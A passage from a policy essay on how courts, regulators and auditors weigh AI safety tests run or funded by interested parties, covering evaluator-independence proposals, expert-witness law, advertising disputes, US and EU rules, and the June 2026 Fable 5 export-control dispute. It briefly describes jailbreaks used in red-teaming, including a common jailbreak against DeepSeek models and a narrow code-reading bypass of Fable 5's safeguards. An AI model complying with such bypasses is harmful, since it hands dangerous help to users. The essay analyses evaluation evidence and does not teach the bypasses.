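| Embedded assessment (Charnock and colleagues) | No payment that depends on findings | Disclose and manage them; avoid significant commercial ties | Detailed reports at least quarterly; evaluator keeps editorial control; narrow right to redact |
| Frontier AI auditing (Brundage and colleagues) | Disclose financial relationships; explore alternatives to payment by the developer | Standard terms to prevent shopping for auditors; cooling-off periods in both directions | Summary or redacted report for the public; full report for the board and sometimes regulators |
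| Independent verification (Kalkar and colleagues) | Compulsory fees go into a fund, whose administrator assigns and pays evaluators | No advisory work for companies they evaluate; staff with shares in a company do not assess it | Full report for the company and an oversight body; short structured statement for the public |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Developer may cover costs; no funding depends on results | Disclose them; no developer control over the evaluator's work | Evaluator controls its public report; developer may identify confidential information |

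Only the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues would remove the developer's control over both the choice of evaluator and the payment, as the Gujarat experiment did. The fund would also reserve money for repeating tests, which neither the contributing companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators would record their plan before testing and report planned tests separately from later exploration, which would serve much of the purpose of pre-registration. An arbitrator would decide disputes over refused access. An evaluator that still lacked information could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not get a clean result by withholding records.

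The same proposal would give the public less information than Charnock and colleagues propose. The public would see the evaluation's scope, the overall result and its limitations, but not the supporting evidence. The proposal would also require several new institutions, and a fund administrator that answered to a government could come under political pressure instead of commercial pressure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest keeping the body that licenses evaluators separate from government if necessary. Some of them work for Humane Intelligence, an organisation in the same field, so they may have an interest in the market they propose.

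Brundage and colleagues' main addition is a scale of four assurance levels, based on how much an auditor had to take on trust. At the first level, the highest that current practice reaches, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess particular systems. The second requires more non-public information and covers risks across the whole company. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Readers need to know the terms of payment as well as the level, because a developer could give deep access to a firm it had chosen and was paying, and a high level would not make that firm financially independent.

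AEF-1 and the embedded-assessment terms rely largely on disclosure and on the evaluator's control of its report. Developers can adopt these worthwhile measures without waiting for a law. In a public letter in September, signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators asked for broad access, protection from retaliation and similar control over their findings. But disclosure may not be enough, because knowing about the conflict of interest did not make audit reports in Gujarat more accurate. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all knew who paid for the audits, and all of them told Duflo and colleagues that the system produced unreliable information.

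Developers could voluntarily set up a central fund. Kalkar and colleagues point to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board's first six years, and the trust holds the members' contracts. This gives the board some protection from reprisals over a particular decision, but the board still relies on Meta for more money. AI evaluators paid from a similar trust would have less reason to please a developer until the money began to run out.

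## How courts treat tests paid for or run by an interested party

American courts let each side in a lawsuit choose and pay its own expert witnesses, much as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors. The main safeguard is that the other side can question those experts under oath and bring in experts of its own. Judges therefore seldom exclude evidence just because an interested party paid for it. They usually let jurors hear about the payment and decide how much it matters.

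### Admissibility and weight

The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury may hear it. The jury then decides how much weight to give it. Excluding a test result has the same effect as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which would leave jurors' beliefs unchanged. If the judge admits the result, jurors can discount it as much as they think right.

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows experts to give an opinion if they are qualified and the opinion is relevant and reliable. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California summarised the rule this way in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Since a 2023 amendment, the side offering the expert has had to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions. The rule doesn't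 require experts to be disinterested.

In that case, Musk's damages expert estimated that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value was due to Musk's contributions, and the defendants objected that the expert had cherry-picked convenient factors. Gonzalez Rogers, quoting earlier rulings, replied that this objection concerned the weight of the testimony, which the jury decides, and not its admissibility. A judge might rule the same way if a developer chose flattering safety tests, leaving the opposing lawyers to tell the jury what was missing. Those lawyers would be more likely to find out than most readers of a system card, because each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other.

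### Research done for a lawsuit

Judges are warier of research done for the purpose of testifying. The leading discussion is the opinion of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995). Two children born with limb defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that their mothers had taken. The Supreme Court had ruled that federal judges must check whether expert testimony rests on sound scientific method, and had sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit to apply that test.

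Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that "one very significant fact" was whether the experts had done their research independently of the litigation or had formed their opinions in order to testify. He trusted independent research more because nobody had offered the experts money for a particular conclusion, and because their earlier findings limit how far they can adjust their testimony to suit a client. He added that independent research has to meet certain standards to attract funding, and that usually only a few scientists are working on the exact question in a case, which makes it harder for a party to shop around for a convenient opinion. Shopping around resembles selective reporting, because the jury usually doesn't hear from the experts whom the party consulted and rejected.

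The Ninth Circuit did not hold payment itself against an expert, since few experts testify for free. Research done for a lawsuit could be admissible if it had been peer reviewed. Without peer review, the experts had to explain exactly how they reached their conclusions and cite an objective source, such as a published article, that supported their method. The court also made an exception for fields such as fingerprint and DNA analysis, whose main use is in court.

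None of the families' experts had studied Bendectin's effect on limb defects before a lawyer hired them, and none had published their work on the drug. These facts alone did not decide the case, because the court would have given most of the experts another chance to defend their methods if their conclusions had been strong enough to prove the families' claim.

The families had to show that Bendectin had more likely than not caused their children's defects. About one baby in 1,000 has such a defect anyway. If a drug raised the rate to 1.5 in 1,000, it would be responsible for only a third of the cases among exposed children, so any one case would probably have another cause. The drug would have to more than double the rate to be the more likely cause, and none of the statistical experts claimed that it did. A safety evaluation could fail in court for a similar reason, because evidence that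 a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of test conversations does not show that its advice caused a particular injury.

Publishing an article after joining a lawsuit may not help an expert much. According to a summary on the legal website Syfert, the Ninth Circuit presumed in another Merrell Dow case in 1996 that a financial incentive connected with litigation had influenced a scientist, because he was already a plaintiff's witness in a different case when he published his article.

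This approach would probably favour AI developers over people who sue them. A developer tests its models before release as part of normal business, so its results predate most lawsuits about those models. An injured user's expert would usually start testing after the injury and would have to meet the stricter requirements. Yet the developer also had a commercial interest in the results when it ran its tests. Kozinski trusted independent research partly because researchers had to satisfy outside funders, and a developer that pays for its own tests has none.

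### Experts who favour the side that hired them

Experts may lean towards their client even when nobody has selected them for their views. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same case files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

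The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The bias was larger on a psychopathy checklist that calls for judgement than on a test based mainly on facts such as age and past convictions. On the checklist, the gap reached about 0.85 standard deviations for one offender.

In a real case, lawyers can also pick experts who already lean their way, so the total difference between the two sides' experts is probably larger. The closest parallel in AI is a person grading long conversations for signs of deception or manipulation. A grader who counts how many of 100 fixed questions a model refused has less room to favour an employer, though the employer could still have chosen the questions.

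### The Exxon footnote

In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court refused to rely on a group of studies because of who had paid for them. The case concerned punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Punitive damages are meant to punish the company and are added to the victims' compensation. The Court ruled that in maritime cases they should generally be no higher than that compensation, and so reduced Exxon's from $2.5 billion to $507 million.

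Researchers had studied how predictable punitive damages are by giving many mock juries the same hypothetical case. In footnote 17 of the Court's opinion, Justice David Souter listed four of the resulting works and wrote that because Exxon had partly funded the research, "we decline to rely on it". The Court still reduced the punitive damages against Exxon. Jeffrey Rachlinski, a law professor at Cornell, thought that the studies were very good and that they seemed to have influenced the justices.

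In the footnote, the justices were deciding which background research to use in their own reasoning, not ruling on admissibility. The studies came out after the 1994 trial, so Exxon's opponents could not question the researchers about them in front of the jury. The justices therefore had more reason for caution than a trial judge who can let both sides question a witness.

Most commentators welcomed the refusal. Epstein and Clarke (2010), in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, argue that it was a mistake, partly because it punishes disclosure. A court can ignore researchers who disclose company funding, but it may unknowingly cite others who do not. None of the top 20 American law reviews that Epstein and Clarke asked had a policy on disclosing competing interests.

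Epstein and Clarke also found that the Court had not applied its own rule consistently. It cited with approval a study that used a database from the research organisation RAND, whose clients and contributors included large drug companies and an insurer. It also cited a study in which four of the seven authors worked for the National Center for State Courts, whose long-standing sponsors included the ExxonMobil Foundation. Epstein and Clarke think rejecting that study would have been absurd, but the footnote's logic might require it.

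Their other main objection is that the Court ignored the quality of the research. It refused to rely on a book from the University of Chicago Press but cited a RAND draft that, according to its own preface, had not been peer-reviewed. Epstein and Clarke want courts to ask whether other researchers can reproduce a study's results, whether the study measures what it claims to measure, and whether its authors disclose their interests. They accept that funding from an interested party justifies extra scepticism, and they take no position on whether the Exxon studies would pass these tests.

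The argument about disclosure is convincing and applies directly to AI. If courts followed footnote 17, Epoch AI would have been better off never revealing that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Courts would also lose much of the evidence about closed models.

Epstein and Clarke suggest that companies usually fund scholars whose work they already like. They offer this in the scholars' defence, but it means that a company can bias a whole field without corrupting anybody. If Exxon funds only researchers who expect juries to be erratic, each study may be honest and reproducible while research by people who expect the opposite goes unfunded. Checking each study's method wouldn't reveal this bias. It is therefore harder to decide whether method alone should determine how much a study counts than whether the Court should have read these studies.

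### When advertisers claim that "tests prove" something

Advertising disputes are closer to AI developers' situation, because companies cite tests of their own and their competitors' products to win customers. The Lanham Act, a federal law, lets a company sue over false statements in a competitor's commercial advertising or promotion. In *Castrol, Inc. v. Quaker State Corporation* (1992), the Second Circuit explained that what the suing company must prove depends on whether the advertisement mentions tests.

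An advertiser that says tests prove its product is better gains credibility with customers but becomes easier to challenge in court. A competitor then needs to show only that the tests do not establish the claim, because they are unreliable or measured something else. If the advertisement had not cited tests, the competitor would have to prove that the product isn't better.

Quaker State's television commercial claimed that "tests prove" its motor oil gave better protection when an engine started. Rohm and Haas, which made an additive in the oil, had run the tests. In 1991 it timed how long oils took to reach parts of a very cold engine. Quaker State's took 345 seconds, and four competitors' oils, including Castrol's, took between 430 and 510. Rohm and Haas did not measure engine wear in those tests, but it had in 1987, when it compared Quaker State's oil with a generic one. It found no significant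 difference in wear, even though Quaker State's oil flowed much faster.

Quaker State needed an expert to argue that oil that flows faster must protect an engine better. The trial judge did not find its expert credible, partly because Quaker State or its industry association had funded much of his research. The judge also noted that the expert had relied on papers supplied by Quaker State and Rohm and Haas, and had reached his conclusion before learning of the 1987 tests. Castrol's three experts testified that oil left over from the last drive protects the engine until new oil arrives. Although Castrol, a competitor, had hired them, the judge believed them, partly because Rohm and Haas's own results supported their testimony.

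The judge ordered Quaker State to stop claiming that its oil gave better protection, whether or not it mentioned tests, and the Second Circuit upheld the order. Banning the claim even when it didn't mention tests required proof that the oil was not better, which the 1987 tests provided. A company's unfavourable results can therefore help a competitor win this harder kind of case. Judges don't always agree on what the harder standard requires. In *Castrol Inc. v. Pennzoil Company and Pennzoil Products Company*, a later dispute over motor oil, a dissenting judge thought the trial court had used the wrong legal criteria.

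Even a good test can fail to support an advertisement. Clorox developed a new way of testing roach baits after becoming dissatisfied with the results of its old method. It then advertised that its bait killed "up to 98%" of roaches and a competitor's "no more than 60%". In *SC Johnson & Son, Inc. v. Clorox Co* (1996), a federal judge in New York praised the new method as a tool for developing products and had little doubt that Clorox's bait was the better one. But the judge blocked the commercial because the tests did not show what would happen in people's homes. In four of Clorox's other field tests, its bait had reduced roach numbers by averages of 84%, 45%, 34% and 30%.

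Clorox would probably have been allowed to advertise that tests proved its bait killed more roaches, because the judge objected to the percentages, not the ranking. The same distinction would matter for an AI developer. If a developer's tests show that its model refuses 98% of harmful requests and a rival's refuses 60%, they may be good evidence that the first model is safer without showing that ordinary users will see similar rates. A slogan based on a system card would almost certainly count as commercial advertising, but it is uncertain whether the card itself would.

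The American advertising industry also has its own review body, the National Advertising Division (NAD), which recommends changes to claims it finds unsupported. *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, an article by Kilpatrick, a law firm that advises advertisers, describes a case NAD closed in August 2026. SafelyYou, which sells an AI system that detects falls in care homes, advertised the system as "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs". NAD opened the case itself, without a complaint from a competitor.

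SafelyYou had a lot of evidence, including an analysis of more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 care communities over five years. But it acknowledged in its own report that the data could not show that the system had caused the improvements, so NAD found the word "proven" unsupported. NAD accepted a narrower claim that falls had dropped by 40% and emergency room visits by 80% in the communities SafelyYou serves. That claim also suggests that the system caused the declines, so NAD's distinction is not entirely clear. SafelyYou's product is much narrower than a frontier model, but a developer that advertises its model as "proven safe" would face the same demand for tests that support those exact words.

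### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit raised the question of how a court should treat claims from a rival developer, because Musk also controls xAI. Before the trial, he asked the judge to keep evidence about xAI's business from the jury. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude most of it in her order of 25 March 2026. She held that Musk's involvement in a competitor was "highly relevant" and that his credibility and possible financial incentives were directly at issue, but she would not allow a lengthy inquiry into xAI's corporate documents. Jurors could therefore hear both Musk's criticisms and evidence of what he might gain.

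Gonzalez Rogers was stricter about letting OpenAI use other institutions' credibility to support its case. The law firm WilmerHale had investigated the events around the OpenAI board's 2023 dismissal of Altman, who later returned as chief executive. She allowed OpenAI's witnesses to testify that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She reasoned that OpenAI could not use the investigation to strengthen its position unless the court examined the investigation itself, and she did not want a trial within the trial. She also barred OpenAI from telling jurors what the attorneys general of California and Delaware had decided about its restructuring. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have questioned the offices about their decisions.

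These rulings suggest that a developer may have trouble using an outside evaluator's favourable report in court if nobody from the evaluator testifies. Without that testimony, jurors would hear that an independent body had approved a model but not who chose the tests, how long they took or what the developer removed from the report. Musk had similarly complained that OpenAI was disclosing parts of the WilmerHale investigation while keeping others confidential.

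The same principle limited Musk's evidence. His lawyers could not use a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he had left the company. The posts were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true. But the lawyers could use testimony in which Helen Toner, a former board member, answered questions about an article on AI regulation that she had co-written. The judge considered whether somebody could question the executive and Toner about their own words, not whether they were biased.

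Musk's expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who charged $5,000 an hour, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). OpenAI tried to exclude Russell's testimony, but the judge allowed three of his four opinions: that AI is a powerful technology, that it carries substantial risks without further work on controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it despite those risks. Russell had offered no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices, but the judge thought his general testimony could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit.

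The judge excluded Russell's fourth opinion, that AI's risks could become catastrophic. His report cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them. Experts may not simply repeat what others have said, and the judge also found that the danger of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighed the value of unsupported probabilities. On 30 April, after Musk's lawyers tried again, she ruled that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

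The judge excluded the probabilities because Russell had not worked them out or endorsed them. His fee played no part in these rulings. An expert who repeats a developer's published test scores without checking them could face the same objection.

### What jurors heard about OpenAI's and xAI's safety

The trial produced little real comparison of xAI's and OpenAI's safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk argued the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to profit from it, then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI's safety protocols. According to LiFO's *Μασκ vs OpenAI*, Musk answered that OpenAI could not be safe because it aimed to make a profit. When Savitt pressed him about a "safety card", an informal term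 for a document like a system card, Musk asked why it would be a card.

Musk's joke doesn't prove that he had never read one, but his answer rested on OpenAI's motives and cited no test of its models. The same reasoning would count against xAI. Musk had also lost a fight to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Savitt suggested that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had been trained on racist and sexist material, and Musk replied that reading something racist does not make a person racist. Neither exchange gave jurors a way to compare the safety of the two companies' models.

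Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave more specific evidence about the company. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, relays this account from other reporting. Murati now runs a competing developer, Thinking Machines Lab, which is a reason for caution. But she was testifying under oath about a conversation she had taken part in, and OpenAI's lawyers could look for records that contradicted her.

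The verdict doesn't show what jurors thought of any of this, because they found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2026). They took two hours to decide after three weeks of testimony.

### A developer's own tests as evidence against it

In both the Quaker State and SafelyYou cases, some of the most damaging evidence came from the company's own side. People suing AI developers over injuries also try to use the companies' internal records. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a single week, and that its monitoring system had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content without ending the conversations. OpenAI has denied responsibility.

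The rules of evidence make a developer's own test records easier to use against it than in its favour. A party's own statements do not count as hearsay when its opponent offers them, so the family of an injured user can generally present a developer's report that its model failed a test. This rule rests more on fairness between opponents than on a belief that such statements are always true. To present a good result, a developer normally has to bring a witness who can answer questions about it, or rely on an exception such as the one for routine business records.

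This creates a risk that developers will test less, or have lawyers supervise their tests in the hope of keeping them confidential. The Capital One case suggests the second tactic has limits. The bank said its consultant's report was for litigation, but had to hand it over because it would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. A developer's routine safety evaluations look much more like business records than legal advice. Testing less is also risky, because plaintiffs can argue that the lack of testing was negligent, as Raine's parents did.

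### A rival's safety evaluation in court

None of these rulings concerned a safety evaluation that one AI developer had run on another's model. The pretrial order in Musk's case does not mention one, and it is unclear whether any other court has ruled on the question. Existing rules still give some idea of how a court would treat such an evaluation.

Suppose somebody injured by advice from GPT-4.1 sued OpenAI and wanted to use Anthropic's 2025 finding that the model readily helped with harmful requests. Anthropic did that work before the lawsuit and published its methods, both of which would help under the Ninth Circuit's approach. The plaintiff would probably need an Anthropic researcher to testify, because the report would otherwise be hearsay. OpenAI could tell jurors that Anthropic was a competitor, just as it could tell them about Musk and xAI, and could point out that Anthropic's testing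 software had handicapped OpenAI's models. The judge would also ask whether the tests were relevant to the injury. Evidence that a model helped simulated users make drugs would be of little use in a case about bad medical advice.

A test that xAI ran after suing OpenAI would face more resistance. xAI's researchers would need more than their own word to show that the method was sound, and they would have to disclose the prompts, settings and number of attempts so that OpenAI's experts could repeat the test. Failed or contradictory runs would probably come out when the two sides exchanged documents, so a court could see more of the results than readers of a published report usually can.

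The plaintiff in the GPT-4.1 case might not need Anthropic's evidence, because OpenAI had reported the same weakness itself. OpenAI's statements would be easier to admit as evidence than Anthropic's, and OpenAI could hardly ask the jury to distrust them as a competitor's claims.

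## How regulators use developers' own results

A regulator judging a new product may have little evidence except its maker's tests, whereas judges in a lawsuit usually hear evidence from both sides, each with a stake in the outcome. Regulators usually accept the maker's tests under conditions that make bias harder, and drug agencies have the most developed set of conditions.

### The drug-approval model

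Drug companies pay for and run most of the trials on which the FDA, the US drug regulator, bases its approvals. Before a company first gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA its plan, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. The company and the agency usually also discuss the design of the large final trials. After the trials, the company submits data on individual patients as well as averages, so FDA statisticians can redo the analysis. Inspectors visit some trial sites and compare patients' records with what the company submitted.

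Since 1999, the FDA has also required companies to disclose certain financial interests of the doctors who ran their trials, such as shares in the company. If an interest casts serious doubt on the data, the agency mainly responds with closer checking, such as inspecting the site or asking for more analyses or another study. In the worst cases, it can refuse to count the trial.

This system partly protects the FDA from selective reporting, because the agency can consider failed trials that were never published in a journal, such as those Turner's group found in FDA files. The FDA's conditions are meant to make a company's report nearly as reliable as a neutral tester's.

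Companies accept these conditions because they cannot sell a new drug without approval. No AI regulator in Europe or the United States has a general power to approve models before release.

### European rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by red-teaming, and to document the results. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework, which is the company's policy for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. The code also asks signatories to use qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched but found none. NPR describes outside evaluation under the Act as a recommendation.

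Since August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a developer and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or the source code, and fine developers that refuse.

The Act does not require the Commission to give less weight to developers' own tests. But developers have more reason to report a result accurately if the Commission may repeat the test, and repeat measurements were one part of the successful reforms in Gujarat. Repeating only the tests that a developer reported would not reveal any tests it left out.

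### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved. This tells readers something about the source of the results, but readers must decide for themselves how much to discount them. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

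California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. Enforcement depends largely on what the developer promised. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Frameworks often stated that a company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, which gives a regulator little to enforce. Several measured risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company violating its framework.

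The criteria were demanding, but a company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%. A law that punishes developers for breaking their promises may also encourage them to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already weakened without a clear explanation.

SB 53 followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had commissioned. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish more and outsiders can check their claims, along with legal protection for outside evaluators. SB 53 adopted more of the recommendations on publishing than of those on outside checking. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's three leaders, later accepted a senior post at Anthropic. His move shows how easily people move between advising governments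 and working for the companies concerned, but it is no evidence of bias in the report, which called for closer scrutiny of developers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, resembles California's law. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither law requires an outside evaluator to test a model.

Illinois will require more from 2028, when large frontier developers will need a yearly independent audit concerning catastrophic risk under SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Kalkar and colleagues describe several weaker laws. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate independent verification organisations but does not make developers use them. Connecticut has set up a pilot programme for up to five such organisations, and Virginia is studying whether they would be useful.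 An audit does not necessarily involve new tests, since an auditor may review a developer's risk assessment without running the model.

Congress could replace this patchwork. The proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require licensed outside organisations to assess large developers every six months. A separate bipartisan draft from June 2026 would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

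### Federal testing and the September pledge

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, established voluntary federal testing. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

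The government can therefore judge a model's abilities for itself, but outsiders cannot see the benchmark or the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House is also keeping its framework for this testing secret. The public therefore cannot tell how much weight officials give to developers' own results.

The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

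*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the AI companies were "going to be policing each other". However, the voluntary pledge does not provide for rivals to test each other. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned "so much faith in self-policing". The pledge leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

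The pledge also marked a change in how the administration treated outside evaluators. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials had distrusted them for their ideological leanings. Many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. The officials were discounting a source because of its beliefs instead of its financial interests. There is some justification for this, but a regulator that dismisses evaluators for their beliefs and accepts developers' self-tests has corrected for ideological bias and not for financial bias.

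| Rule or pledge | Who must test | Who may check | Does the source change the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | The drug's maker | The FDA, using patient data and site inspections | Sometimes; a conflict can lead to more checks or exclusion |
| EU AI Act | The developer | The Commission or experts it appoints | No set discount |
| California's SB 53 | The developer assesses catastrophic risk | The state can enforce the developer's published framework | No, but the developer must disclose outsiders' role |
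| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer, under its own framework | The state can enforce the law's duties | No set discount |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer assesses catastrophic risk | An independent auditor, every year | No set discount, but an outside audit is compulsory |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Nobody; participation is voluntary | Federal agencies, if the developer gives access | Agencies run their own classified tests |
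| September 2026 pledge | Nobody is legally bound | An external auditor | Not specified |

### Government tests of Chinese models

A government that runs its own tests avoids relying on a developer, but it may favour its own industry. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business. Trump's June order also lists "global AI dominance" as an aim of federal cybersecurity policy.

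In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. It reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The models in that evaluation are now old, but CAISI has continued to test Chinese releases, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

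Lutnick's remarks explain why the department welcomed the result, but they don't show that CAISI biased it. Small differences in settings also can't easily explain a gap of 86 percentage points. But the gap may partly reflect safety filters, which can affect a closed model's score and which a downloaded model comes without. A business that adds its own filters to DeepSeek might see a much smaller gap.

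Readers who share The Decoder's suspicion of a political agenda behind the 2026 evaluation can download DeepSeek's weights and run other tests, an option that critics of closed models lack. CAISI could make this more useful by publishing enough of its prompts and settings for others to repeat its work. Readers have to take its unpublished programming test more on trust.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

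In June 2026 the United States restricted models from Anthropic, a domestic developer, which suggests that governments do not simply favour their own companies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of trusted users. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop providing the models to any foreign national, citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

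The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much notice the company received, as well as about the risk. A person familiar with Anthropic said the government had given it 90 minutes to act. But Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

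Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it examine the safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

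Later tests supported Anthropic on the particular finding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an interest in the result and ran the test after the shutdown. But anyone could try the other developers' models, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as well short of cutting-edge.

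The comparison matters because almost every model has some narrow jailbreak. Suppose testers would find one in every model with a dangerous flaw in its safeguards and in 95% of models without such a flaw. Finding a jailbreak would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05, so a reader who had estimated a 20% chance of a dangerous flaw should raise that to about 21%. Evidence that the jailbreak gave users something they could not get from weaker models would have been much more informative.

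The government still had a reasonable argument for caution. Anthropic itself had described the underlying model as unusually good at hacking, and one successful bypass might lead testers to worse ones. Even if the first finding was weak, that could justify a short pause to investigate, with a clear explanation and a timetable for testing. But Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the concern.

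The controls lasted until 30 June. During that time Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did say this about the old ones, that was awkward for the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI and had imposed the controls. Lutnick, however, said only that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

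Existing hostility between the government and Anthropic makes the government's judgement harder to assess. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Anthropic had sued, alleging retaliation. This history gave officials a possible motive to treat Anthropic harshly, but doesn't establish that they did. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 later that month, which suggests its worries extended beyond Anthropic.

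The legal basis was also uncertain. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules do not normally cover remote use of a model. Anthropic and some of its critics supported giving the government power to block dangerous models, but Anthropic wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. Brad Carson of the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise asked for consistent rules free of political favouritism, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

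### Acting on another developer's test

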